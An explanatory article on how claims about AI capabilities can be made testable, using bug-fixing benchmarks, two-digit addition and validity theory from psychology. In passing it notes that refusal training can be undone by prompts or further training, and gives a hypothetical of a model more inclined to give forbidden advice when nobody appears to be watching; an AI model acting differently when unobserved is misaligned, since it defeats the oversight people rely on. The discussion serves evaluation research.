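# Operational definitions of AI capability claims: criteria, conditions, falsifiers and strength of evidence

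## What does a claim about an AI system's abilities have to say before it can be tested?

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do a stated kind of task. Companies make such claims when they release a model, researchers make them in papers, and some laws now depend on them. Many contain words that nobody can check directly, such as "reasoning" or "expert-level". The usual remedy is an operational definition, which gives a procedure for testing whether a term applies and states which observations count for or against it. For example, "the soup is hot" becomes testable once someone says where to put the thermometer and what reading counts as hot. AI capabilities are harder to define this way, and the people who write such definitions borrow from the philosophy of science, psychological measurement and statistics.

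Claims made in plain words can be ambiguous too. A speaker could mean at least five things by the invented example "this system can fix software bugs", though most people would say they understand it.

### Five readings of "can", and a denial

The weakest reading is that the system has fixed a bug once. One well-documented case is enough to show this, provided somebody inspects the program rather than relying on the system's own account. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, illustrates this with a flight-booking agent. The agent may report that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

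A speaker may instead mean that the system fixes bugs at some stated rate. The evidence then has to cover many bugs, chosen by a rule that does not favour the system, and the speaker has to say how to count repeated attempts. Anthropic describes two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a system fixes a certain bug in 75% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@3 is the relevant measure for a programmer who can pick the best of three proposed fixes, and pass^3 is more relevant to a company that lets the system change its code unattended.

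A claim that an AI system fixes bugs "as well as professionals" can be tested only by comparison with professionals working on the same bugs under the same rule for success. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that the professionals' success rate must be measured too. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written fixes mixed with 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted. The reviewers did not know which were which. They accepted only about 68% of the human fixes, so judging the AI fixes against a perfect score would have held them to a higher standard than the professionals met. METR does not treat the study as an equal comparison, because the models had one attempt each and human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

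That the system helps people fix bugs is a separate claim, which is tested by comparing people working with and without the system. In an early-2025 experiment, METR randomly decided for each task whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Yet METR points out that the best models of that time could complete 40% to 52% of the problems in a widely used bug-fixing test on their own. A system can evidently solve many such problems alone and still slow down the people who use it.

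In a follow-up experiment, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time returning developers spent on tasks by 18%, with an uncertainty range from 38% less time to 9% more. However, 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence for how large. The estimated benefit also depends on which output is measured. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers, estimates that successive generations of AI coding tools together raised the number of code changes by 180% and the number of software releases by 30%.

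The fifth reading is that the system would fix bugs if someone prompted it well. Philosophers disagree about what such conditional statements mean, but this one remains a prediction until someone tries the better prompts. METR considers it likely that better prompting would remove many of the faults its maintainers found. That seems a reasonable guess, though the study did not test it.

The claim "this system cannot fix software bugs" is much broader than it looks. Ten failures in a row are strong evidence against a high success rate, but almost no evidence against the claim that the system would succeed with better instructions. The task itself may also be at fault. Anthropic warns that, with the best current models, a score of 0% over many attempts is most often the sign of a broken task. Evidence for "cannot" has to come from tasks that somebody has shown to be solvable, and from testers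 who made a serious effort to get the system to succeed.

### The vocabulary of a test

A model, such as GPT-5, is the network of numbers that training produces. A system is a model together with whatever surrounds it in use, such as a coding assistant that runs GPT-5 inside a programmer's editor. During a test, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. A model that can only reply in text may suggest a fix for a bug, but the same model in a harness that lets it open files and run the program can try the fix, read the error message and try again. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

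A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test mentioned above, has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, all written in Python. The task family is all the tasks a claim covers, and a benchmark is a sample from it, sometimes an unrepresentative one. For example, a claim about "software bugs" covers bugs in phone apps and old banking software, but SWE-bench Verified includes neither.

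The success condition is the rule for deciding whether an attempt at a task succeeded. SWE-bench Verified has two sets of automated tests for each problem, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Tests in the first set fail until the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set, which pass both before and after the fix, are used to catch damage to other parts of the code. An attempt succeeds only if every test passes, and the model never sees the tests.

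Passing the tests is an imperfect measure of whether a fix is correct. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. Tests can also be too lenient. Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Changing the success condition from "passes the tests" to "a maintainer would accept it" therefore cuts the score by about half for the same models and code.

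The two organisations' findings on over-strict tests seem slightly at odds, since METR looked at rejected fixes for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of them. But an over-strict test does harm only when it rejects a correct fix, and most of the fixes in METR's small sample seem to have been wrong anyway.

A construct is an abstract property that testers cannot observe and have to infer from performance. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "mathematical reasoning", in contrast to accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook, which anyone can measure directly. The further a claim goes beyond what testers measured, the stronger the evidence has to be, and psychologists have a set of checks for the step from measurement to claim. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, also by Reuel, describes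 a model that scored 87% on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions. One person might conclude from the score that the model has graduate-level reasoning, another that it can write a research paper, and a third that it can help with school homework. Bug-fixing is a convenient example because testers can observe most of it directly, although "is a good programmer" would be a construct.

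Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a system's best performance, through prompts, tools or further training. Telling the system to run the project's existing tests before it submits a fix is a small example.

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, only the identification number of one SWE-bench Verified problem, and the model returned details of the problem description and the official fix word for word. A correct answer to that problem would be weak evidence that the model can fix a bug it has not seen before.

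A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated tests, it contains the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. A system that fixes 15 of 20 sampled bugs has a measured rate of 75% and a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 89%. If it fixes 150 of 200, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 69% to 80%.

### Four parts of a testable claim

To see what the bug-fixing sentence lacks, a reader can check it, like any capability claim, for an observable criterion, validity conditions, a falsifier, and an indication of how mature the evidence is. This four-part scheme draws on several literatures, and no standards body has issued it. It overlaps with shorter checklists such as the one in Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers by several of the *Measurement to Meaning* researchers. That checklist covers what someone is claiming,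 what they tested, and whether the two match.

The observable criterion is the measured outcome and the level it must reach. For the claim that a system "can fix software bugs", the criterion might be that maintainers accept at least some minimum share of its fixes. People tend to leave out the level, and then any score above zero is enough to support the claim.

Validity conditions are what must be true of the system, the test or the setting for a result to count as evidence about the claim. The bugs must not have been in the training data. The tests must accept correct fixes and reject wrong ones, and the tested system, including its harness, must be the one customers will get. When a condition fails, the claim may still be true, but the result no longer supports it.

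OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro as its successor. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, some because the tests reject good fixes and others because they accept incomplete ones. The paper withdraws OpenAI's recommendation.

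A falsifier is a result, stated in advance, that would oblige the claimant to withdraw or narrow the claim. For a bug-fixing claim, it could be an acceptance rate below the promised minimum on a new set of bugs. The result has to be stated in advance because the claimant can otherwise explain away a failure by blaming a careless prompt or an unusual bug. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that institutions set their standards of evidence before testing wherever feasible. A falsifier is easier to specify when "can" means "succeeds at a stated rate" than when it means "would succeed if well prompted", because there is always another prompt to try. In the second case, the claimant has to limit the effort allowed, say to a week's work by a skilled engineer.

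Evidence maturity is how far the evidence has come from a single demonstration towards repeated, independent and realistic tests. A video of the system fixing one bug is at the low end. A developer's own score on a public benchmark is better, and a trial that outsiders run on new bugs, judged by the software's maintainers, is better still. METR's study was run by outsiders and judged by maintainers, but it covered only three projects, one harness and old bugs. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR acknowledges that later models might perform differently.

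### Who relies on these claims, and what mistakes cost

A false positive here means accepting that a system has an ability it lacks, and a false negative means concluding that it lacks an ability it has. Which mistake is worse depends on who is asking and about what.

Buyers mostly want to know whether a system can take over particular tasks. A buyer who reads a 60% benchmark score as "60% of our bugs will go away" may cut the staff who would have caught the bad fixes. If buyers wrongly dismiss the system, they keep paying people for work that software could do.

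False positives misdirect researchers' effort and forecasts. False negatives in research papers can spread widely, because later readers cite the abstract and forget which model was tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general, while the typical paper tested models well behind the best available at the time. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they examined gave the date of the test. They give a hypothetical example of a clinical study that tests a small, cheap model without tools or web search. The abstract says "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and the newspaper then says "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". They did not rerun any of the studies on stronger models, so their figures count claims that are too broad for their evidence,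 and it is unknown how many of those claims are also false.

Developers risk both mistakes in their ordinary work, where an inflated score can lead them to train for the test. When the ability is dangerous, the more serious mistake is a false negative, which is concluding that a model lacks an ability it has. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If the models could not do so, the companies spent money on safeguards they did not need and probably refused some harmless requests. The opposite mistake would have been to release a dangerous model without the safeguards. A developer cannot settle the matter from the worst behaviour found in testing, because *The 2026 Singapore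 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that this is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

These problems also affect regulation. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and so carry heavier duties. A wrong classification either burdens a harmless product or lets a risky one avoid those duties. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for better evidence can leave society exposed.

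No single pass mark suits all these people. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* rejects a universal accuracy threshold and asks assessors to justify the evidence they require by the claim, the severity of an error, whether anyone can reverse it, and what the alternatives are. A wrong fix in a hobbyist's game wastes an evening, but one in the software that sets the dose on a hospital pump could injure a patient before anyone noticed, so the hospital should require a higher acceptance rate than the hobbyist.

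## What does it mean for an AI system to be able to do something?

Philosophers have long disagreed about what it means to say that a person "can" do something, and most testers of AI systems use the word without defining it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the philosophical debate to language models. Two-digit addition is a convenient case for comparing the rival accounts because nobody disputes that 23 + 34 is 57, and the accounts differ only over what a model's answer of 57 shows about its abilities.

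### A single success

The naive account is that a single trial shows whether a model has an ability. A tester chooses a problem, such as 23 + 34, and fixes the background conditions, which are everything about the test other than the problem and the model. On this account, the model has the ability if and only if it answers 57.

Harding and Sharadin criticize this naive account. They imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores the question and picks each piece of its reply at random. It will eventually answer 57. It also has a tiny chance of producing any other text a language model produces, so on the naive account it could gain almost any ability by luck. One success is enough for the weakest reading of "can", but a system that can add has to succeed on a range of sums. Harding and Sharadin therefore require reliability, and they treat more reliable success as stronger evidence that a model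 has the ability. They set no general threshold, and note that for a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, a single success may already be a concern.

A single failure proves just as little. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the use of that ability on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. A language model may likewise be unable to reply in the required format but still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses the word "strawberry", which a model may receive as the fragments "str", "aw" and "berry", so that a wrong answer about its letters is more like a failure of eyesight than of reasoning.

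Harding and Sharadin say that an account of ability must explain how a model's competence can stay the same while its performance changes with the prompt. Anyone who attributes a model's failure to performance rather than to a lack of competence should at least be able to produce conditions in which the model succeeds.

### Where the model ends

Whether a prompt or a tool is a background condition depends on what counts as part of the model. The core of a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and scores every possible next token. Other software splits the user's text into tokens and uses the scores to choose the next one. A commercial product may add hidden instructions, content filters and tools.

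Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model and treat the other parts as background, because testers already vary them between evaluations. They regard this choice as largely a convention. It makes sense to count a part as belonging to the model if testers hold it fixed in every evaluation, and if the surrounding software becomes complex enough, the whole system is a new model.

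A chatbot that passes 23 + 34 to a calculator can add, as a system. Whether its core function also gets credit for the addition depends on the convention for classifying the calculator. It gets credit if the calculator counts as a background condition, but not if the model and calculator together count as a new model.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, think that no single choice is right for every purpose, and that the claimant only has to state which one they made. They compare a model behind a content filter to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, although the glass and box together are harder to break. Harding and Sharadin similarly reason that a product with a perfect filter would lack the harmful ability, but the model inside would keep it.

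### Success in some set of conditions

On what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox account, a model can add two-digit numbers if it reliably gets such sums right under some set of background conditions. They suggest that people who build and test models usually have this account in mind. UNIFORM no longer qualifies, and a bad prompt no longer counts against a model that does well with a better one. Such a claim is hard to refute, but Harding and Sharadin object that it is too easy to satisfy.

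Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model replies 57. The reply is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add, because the user supplied the answer. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any rule that turns a problem into an input, so a tester could use the strategy of working out each sum and telling the model to output it. The model would then answer correctly for all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. On the orthodox account, it would therefore be able to add, even though the tester had worked out every sum.

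Harding and Sharadin therefore add a requirement of non-coincidence. An account of ability must explain why accidental successes are not evidence of an ability, and must provide a way to find them. They cite two real cases. In the first, BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as checking whether the two shared enough words. Its performance fell when researchers built examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers. The second is a case of contamination, in which GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

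However, memorising does not always count against a model. Harding and Sharadin allow that somebody who had memorised every Ming vase could fairly claim to be able to tell real ones from forgeries. By the same reasoning, a model that had memorised all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers could add two-digit numbers. But it could not add three-digit numbers, so saying only that it "can add" would be claiming too much.

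### Success when the model tries

According to an old philosophical analysis, a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this analysis for models. On their conditional analysis, a model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the problems if it tries. They say a model "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, and the account does not depend on whether models have intentions.

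To find out whether an output is directed at the task, they propose a perturbation test. The output has to change when the tester changes something relevant to the task and stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. For the question "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" is an irrelevant one. A model that is adding should answer 58 to the altered problem and 57 to the reworded one.

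A model told to output 57 fails the test because it still answers 57 when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34. Its answer is better explained as repeating the user's number, which the tester can check by telling it to output a different one. Harding and Sharadin also consider a user who asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to get 57. That output fails the other condition, because it will probably change when the tester replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". The tester needs to choose perturbations with some care, since changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 is relevant to addition but leaves the correct answer at 57.

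An output can pass the test and still be wrong. Imagine a model that adds each column correctly but always forgets to carry. It answers 52 to 27 + 35, whose sum is 62. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so it is trying to add, and its mistakes count as evidence against the ability. (It gets 23 + 34 right, because that sum needs no carrying.)

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into an evaluation protocol:

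1. Decide what counts as a problem and as a success, and generate many problems.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Give the model every problem and record its outputs.
4. Check whether each output is directed at the task, using a test registered beforehand, and discard the outputs that are not.
5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, in at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the problems it tried. Otherwise conclude that it lacks it.

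For example, a model might answer 152 of 200 sums correctly, or 76%. If 40 of the other 48 outputs were refusals or remarks about something else, the protocol discards them, and the success rate rises to 152 out of 160, or 95%. The registration in step 4 is important because a claimant could otherwise raise the rate by declaring that wrong answers were not attempts. Harding and Sharadin also warn against relying on the result when the model tries only a narrow range of problems.

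Excluding cases where the model didn't try matters most for models trained to refuse harmful requests. Such training relies on people's preferences among the model's outputs, and suitable prompts or a little further training can often undo its effect. Harding and Sharadin conclude that this training usually leaves the ability in place and makes the model less likely to try. A refusal to write hate speech is therefore no evidence that a model cannot write it.

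By the same reasoning, Harding and Sharadin would compare models under the conditions in which each does best, since different prompts suit different models. Using identical prompts may instead compare how well the models handle one way of asking, even though it looks fairer. The perturbation test is meant to exclude prompts that give the answer away.

Harding and Sharadin discuss several limits of the account. A test of behaviour cannot distinguish two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, such as "genuine" understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so there is nothing left to test the second condition with. It is also unclear how much a tester must reword a question before a correct answer rules out memorisation. More generally, several explanations may fit the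 same outputs, and choosing between them may require looking at the computations inside the model.

A different problem arises if refusal training is so effective that no prompt could ever make a model try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, even though it would seem natural to say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that this could be fixed by requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a real probability of producing it. They leave open how to test for "trying" in systems that contain several language models, and how a model's abilities relate to those of its users.

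### Success as a function of difficulty

Even a careful test of two-digit addition under the conditional analysis gives a yes or a no, whereas Voudouris and colleagues want a curve. They treat a capability as a disposition, a stable property that consists in what something would do in given circumstances. An untouched wine glass is fragile, for example, because it would break if struck hard enough. Dispositions come in degrees and can be compared. They also have a causal basis, since properties of the glass and the force of the blow together cause the break.

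In their notation, a disposition is the probability p(v | π, θ), where v stands for the behaviour of interest, π for the features of the situation that affect it, and θ for the properties of the system. The tester holds the system fixed, varies π, and records how often v occurs. The tester does not need to know what goes on inside the system, just as an engineer can find the force that breaks a glass without a theory of glass.

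Voudouris and colleagues use arithmetic as an illustration. Let v be a correct final answer, and suppose that success depends on the number of steps, the number of digits and how complicated the carrying is. The tester can read all three from a problem before any system attempts it. The result is a surface showing how success falls as the problems get harder, or a summary such as the largest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds. Two-digit addition is a small region of that surface, and problems within it still differ, since 23 + 34 needs no carrying and 67 + 85 needs it twice. The illustration is hypothetical, and they report no measurements.

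*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses a related definition. It measures whether a model succeeds at a step after the tester has set the earlier steps it depends on. To apply this to 67 + 85, a tester would ask for the sum with no help, then with the correct result for the right-hand column, and then with a wrong one. A model that succeeds only when given the correct result can finish the sum but cannot be relied on to work out the right-hand column itself.

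Voudouris and colleagues use the same notation for propensities, but with a different π. A capability varies with the demands of a task, and a propensity varies with the incentives in the situation. In their example, a model's inclination to give forbidden advice may depend on how urgent the user's need seems and whether anybody appears to be watching, neither of which makes the advice harder to write. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The conditional analysis similarly separates how often a model tries from how often it succeeds when it tries.

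A system normally does better at a task with more of a capability, but not always with more of a propensity, such as willingness to take risks. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble pays the most on average, at $15. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the $500 gamble, so success requires a moderate willingness to take risks. They model success as the product of a rising curve and a falling curve, which is high only when the propensity is within a certain band. If the band has no upper limit, the product becomes the ordinary rising curve for a capability. In experiments on six families of language models, propensity and capability together predicted performance better than either did alone.

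### What is wrong with an average score?

Most evaluations report the percentage of problems that the system got right, rather than a curve or a list of attempts. Voudouris and colleagues deny that this percentage measures a capability. They compare it to measuring the temperature of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including marked tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. If five of the eight react, the temperature is reported as 62.5%. This figure will tend to be higher for hotter tea, but it also depends on which indicators were used.

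Addition shows the same dependence. Suppose a model gets 98% of sums right when it doesn't have to carry and 60% when it has to carry twice. It scores about 94% on a test with nine easy sums for every hard one, and about 64% if the proportions are reversed. Voudouris and colleagues add that reports of an average often don't specify which system produced it, and that an average gives no basis for predictions about tasks too hard or too dangerous to test. They also doubt that many benchmarks have construct validity, meaning that they measure the property they are supposed to measure.

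Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, looks like an improvement because it estimates how difficult each question is. In the simplest version, a system of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)). The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and about 88% when ability is two units higher. Analysts usually estimate both ability and difficulty from a table of which systems answered which questions correctly.

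Voudouris and colleagues find this circular, because a question counts as difficult when systems fail it, and a system counts as able when it passes questions that others fail. One cannot tell from the numbers why a question is difficult, so 67 + 85 and a sum in Roman numerals could get the same value of b for unrelated reasons. Adding new systems to the table can also change the estimates for an old one, though its ability has not changed. They object only to models based on performance data alone. They accept item response theory in research on human memory, where psychologists can predict from theory which items will be hard. They also acknowledge that some extensions allow predictions beyond the tested questions.

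Average scores are useful for one kind of claim. Voudouris and colleagues concede that, with a representative sample, the average approaches the share of such problems that the system will get right. A shop that wants to know how many of its daily sums a system would get wrong needs that figure, and would gain little from separate scores for sums with and without carrying. For claims that go beyond the sampled mix, the objection to average scores seems to me sound in principle.

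Defenders of item response theory could deal with the shifting estimates by fixing the difficulties once, using a chosen set of systems. The scale would still depend on which systems were chosen, but many useful scales depend on a choice like this. Defenders could also point out that for most abilities nobody knows which features of a task make it difficult. Digits and carries are easy to count in arithmetic, but persuasion has no obvious equivalent. Voudouris and colleagues admit this problem and call it the central scientific challenge for their approach.

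*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best attempt so far to supply the missing features. It rates the demands of each task against written descriptions, separately from any system's results, and uses the ratings to predict success on new tasks and benchmarks. A language model does the rating, so the scales depend on its judgement more than a count of digits would. José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote this paper and both papers on dispositions and propensities above, so their support for one another is not fully independent.

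A more philosophical objection concerns the word "property". *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) doubts that reasoning or morality is something inside a model rather than a pattern in its behaviour. It justifies talking about capabilities on the grounds that doing so is useful for describing and predicting what models do. A tester can still draw the response curve without settling what is inside the model, so the objection applies more directly to the claim that the curve reveals a stable, intrinsic feature.

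### Does the choice of account change the results?

In *Position*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jo and Wilson (2025) argue that every reported score presupposes a theory of capability. An average, for instance, treats the observed score as a true score plus random error. That may be reasonable for people, whose performance varies from day to day, but a model's errors can shift systematically with the wording of a question, the software settings or the earlier conversation. Averaging over more questions will not remove a shift that affects all of them.

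Besides averages and item response theory, Jo and Wilson describe theories that break a task into skills. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction, and these theories estimate each skill separately, allowing for slips by those who have the skills and lucky guesses by those who lack them. A more elaborate version lets some skills depend on others. Jo and Wilson also discuss theories that use response time, which for a language model might mean how much computation it uses on a problem.

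Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models, with at most 7 billion parameters, on eight language and reasoning tasks. They put each question in 20 formats and analysed the answers under four of the theories. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, though item response theory separated them more clearly and with fewer questions. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task's questions were easier. The two skill-based theories gave different estimates of social reasoning. When Jo and Wilson added a separate skill for world knowledge, the models' estimated social reasoning rose markedly, because missing knowledge could now explain some of the failures.

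Scores on the original questions also differed from the average over the reworded ones by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction. On a task about judging causes, two smaller models beat larger ones from the same families with the original wording but lost to them with the varied wording. A brief check on the larger GPT-4.1 models found smaller but still noticeable differences. None of these models is near the 2026 frontier, so the effect sizes may not carry over to frontier models. The agreement on rankings suggests that an average is often enough for someone who only wants to know which model is better.

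Jo and Wilson consider that defence themselves. Developers who need quick feedback may prefer simple scores that everyone can compute, and others may care only whether a benchmark predicts failures in real use. Jo and Wilson want the assumptions stated in both cases, because people tend to reuse scores for broader claims, but they do not call either practice illegitimate. They propose an Evaluation Card on which testers record what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether another plausible theory would lead to the same conclusion.

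### What a claimant has to state

The accounts differ in how much someone must specify when claiming that "this model can add two-digit numbers". The figures in the examples are invented.

| Account | What the claimant has to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The problem, the input and the answer | It answered 57 when asked for 23 + 34. |
| Orthodox | The range of problems, the background conditions and the success rate that counts as reliable | With this prompt, it gets at least 95% of two-digit sums right. |
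| Conditional | The same, plus the test for an attempt and the share of outputs discarded | It gets 95% right of the sums it attempts, and it attempts 80% of them. |
| Dispositional | The exact system, the features that should make problems harder, and the success rate at each level | Without tools, it gets 98% right with no carrying and 60% with two carries. |

The orthodox statement is usually enough for a buyer who knows what mix of sums the model will face, provided the prompt does not contain the answers. A safety tester whose model refuses most requests needs the conditional statement, because the orthodox success rate would not separate refusals from mistakes. Anyone who has tested only shorter sums and wants to predict how the model will do on five-digit ones needs a dispositional claim and some reason to think the curve continues in the same way.

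## How is an abstract ability turned into something observable?

Two-digit addition is easy to test because anyone can check a sum. Claims about AI systems more often use words like "autonomous" or "reasoning", so testers have to choose something observable to stand for them. Whether a score supports the claim depends on that choice as well as on the system.

### From a loose idea to a claim

In 2001, Robert Adcock and David Collier set out steps for making contested concepts in political science observable, and Wallach and colleagues applied them to generative AI in 2025. Researchers start with a background concept, the loose collection of meanings that people attach to a word. They systematise it by choosing an explicit definition, then operationalise the definition by choosing tasks and a scoring rule. Finally, they apply the tasks and scoring rule to particular systems to produce scores.

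SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, can be read in the same way. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI wanted to track how well models can act autonomously, and it narrowed this loose idea to the ability to complete software engineering tasks without help. The tasks are the benchmark's 500 problems, a fix succeeds if it passes every test, and the score is the share of problems solved. The final claim was about risk, because OpenAI treated this ability as a key part of the "Medium" level of model autonomy in its safety framework.

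Each step from the abstract ability to an observable result leaves something out. The definition of autonomy covers only software engineering, so it excludes running a shop unaided, which would also be autonomous. The tasks are all changes to existing programs, although software engineering also includes designing new ones. The automated tests can't judge whether a fix is readable, as a good fix should be.

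According to Salaudeen and colleagues, Wallach and colleagues criticise AI researchers for not separating the choice of what an ability means from the choice of how to test it. If the makers of a benchmark go straight from the word "reasoning" to a set of puzzles, a critic cannot tell whether to object to their idea of reasoning or to their puzzles. Salaudeen and colleagues also allow for working backwards, from an existing score to the claims it can support. They consider this more practical, since the people who make claims are often not the people who built the test.

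### Could the test simply be the definition?

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept means nothing more than the operations by which people measure it. Einstein had shown that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on how somebody measures it, and Bridgman wanted to keep physics from relying on other concepts that nobody had tied to a measurement. On this view, which philosophers call operationism, "bug-fixing ability" could mean whatever SWE-bench Verified measures.

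The usual objection to defining a concept by its test is that every new test defines a new concept. A mercury thermometer and an infrared one would measure two different properties, even if both read 70°C in the same bowl of soup. Bridgman accepted this for length. He held that length measured with rods and length measured with light are strictly two concepts, and that using one name for both is convenient as long as the results agree. Critics such as the philosopher Carl Hempel replied that science would break up into many concepts with no general laws to connect them. Likewise, a score on one coding benchmark would give no reason to expect any particular score on another.

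Operationism also makes it impossible for a test to be wrong. If "fixing a bug" meant passing the tests of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI could not have discovered that those tests reject correct fixes. An operational definition can instead specify a test for a term without claiming that the test captures the term's whole meaning.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the more influential answer in 1955. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. For mathematical reasoning, the network might predict that a system that solves Olympiad problems can also find errors in proofs, and that changing the names in a question doesn't change the system's answers. Two different tests can measure the same construct if both behave as the network predicts, much as the theory of heat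 explains why two thermometers should agree. A test can also fail if its scores don't match those predictions.

Cronbach and Meehl concluded that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", and Salaudeen and colleagues quote them with approval. The same score can support one inference and not another. But a construct is only as clear as the theory around it, and there is not much theory yet for AI systems.

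### One Olympiad score and two claims

Suppose a system correctly answers 15 of 20 questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might claim from this result that the system can also accurately answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues consider both claims and distinguish five kinds of validity, each of which raises a different question about whether the score supports the claim.

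| Kind of validity | For the textbook claim | For the expert-reasoning claim |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the Olympiad questions cover what the textbook covers? | Do they cover all of reasoning, including common sense and the ability to adapt? |
| Criterion | Do systems with higher Olympiad scores do better on the textbook? | Does the score agree with other accepted tests of reasoning? |
| Construct | Hardly arises, since anyone can measure textbook accuracy directly | Does the score reflect reasoning and nothing else, such as memorised solutions? |
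| External | Does the result hold for other question formats? | Does it hold outside competition mathematics? |
| Consequential | Would relying on the score lead to bad decisions about where to use the system? | Would chasing the score make researchers neglect other kinds of reasoning? |

The word "criterion" is used in three senses. Salaudeen and colleagues use it for any property that testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the textbook's questions. In the four-part scheme for reading claims, an observable criterion also includes the level a result must reach, such as 90% of the textbook's questions. Criterion validity means that a score predicts, or agrees with, a separate standard, and that standard is the criterion.

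Which kinds of validity matter most depends on the claim. If someone measures Olympiad accuracy and claims only Olympiad accuracy, content and external validity matter most. If they also make a claim about textbook problems, criterion validity matters too, and a tester can check it by giving several systems both sets of problems.

A claim about reasoning requires construct validity, which Salaudeen and colleagues divide into three parts. A high Olympiad score alone establishes none of them. Structural validity means that the scores reflect the parts the construct should have, such as separate subskills of reasoning. Convergent validity means that the score rises and falls with other measures of reasoning. Discriminant validity means that the score does not rise and fall with measures of something else, such as verbal fluency.

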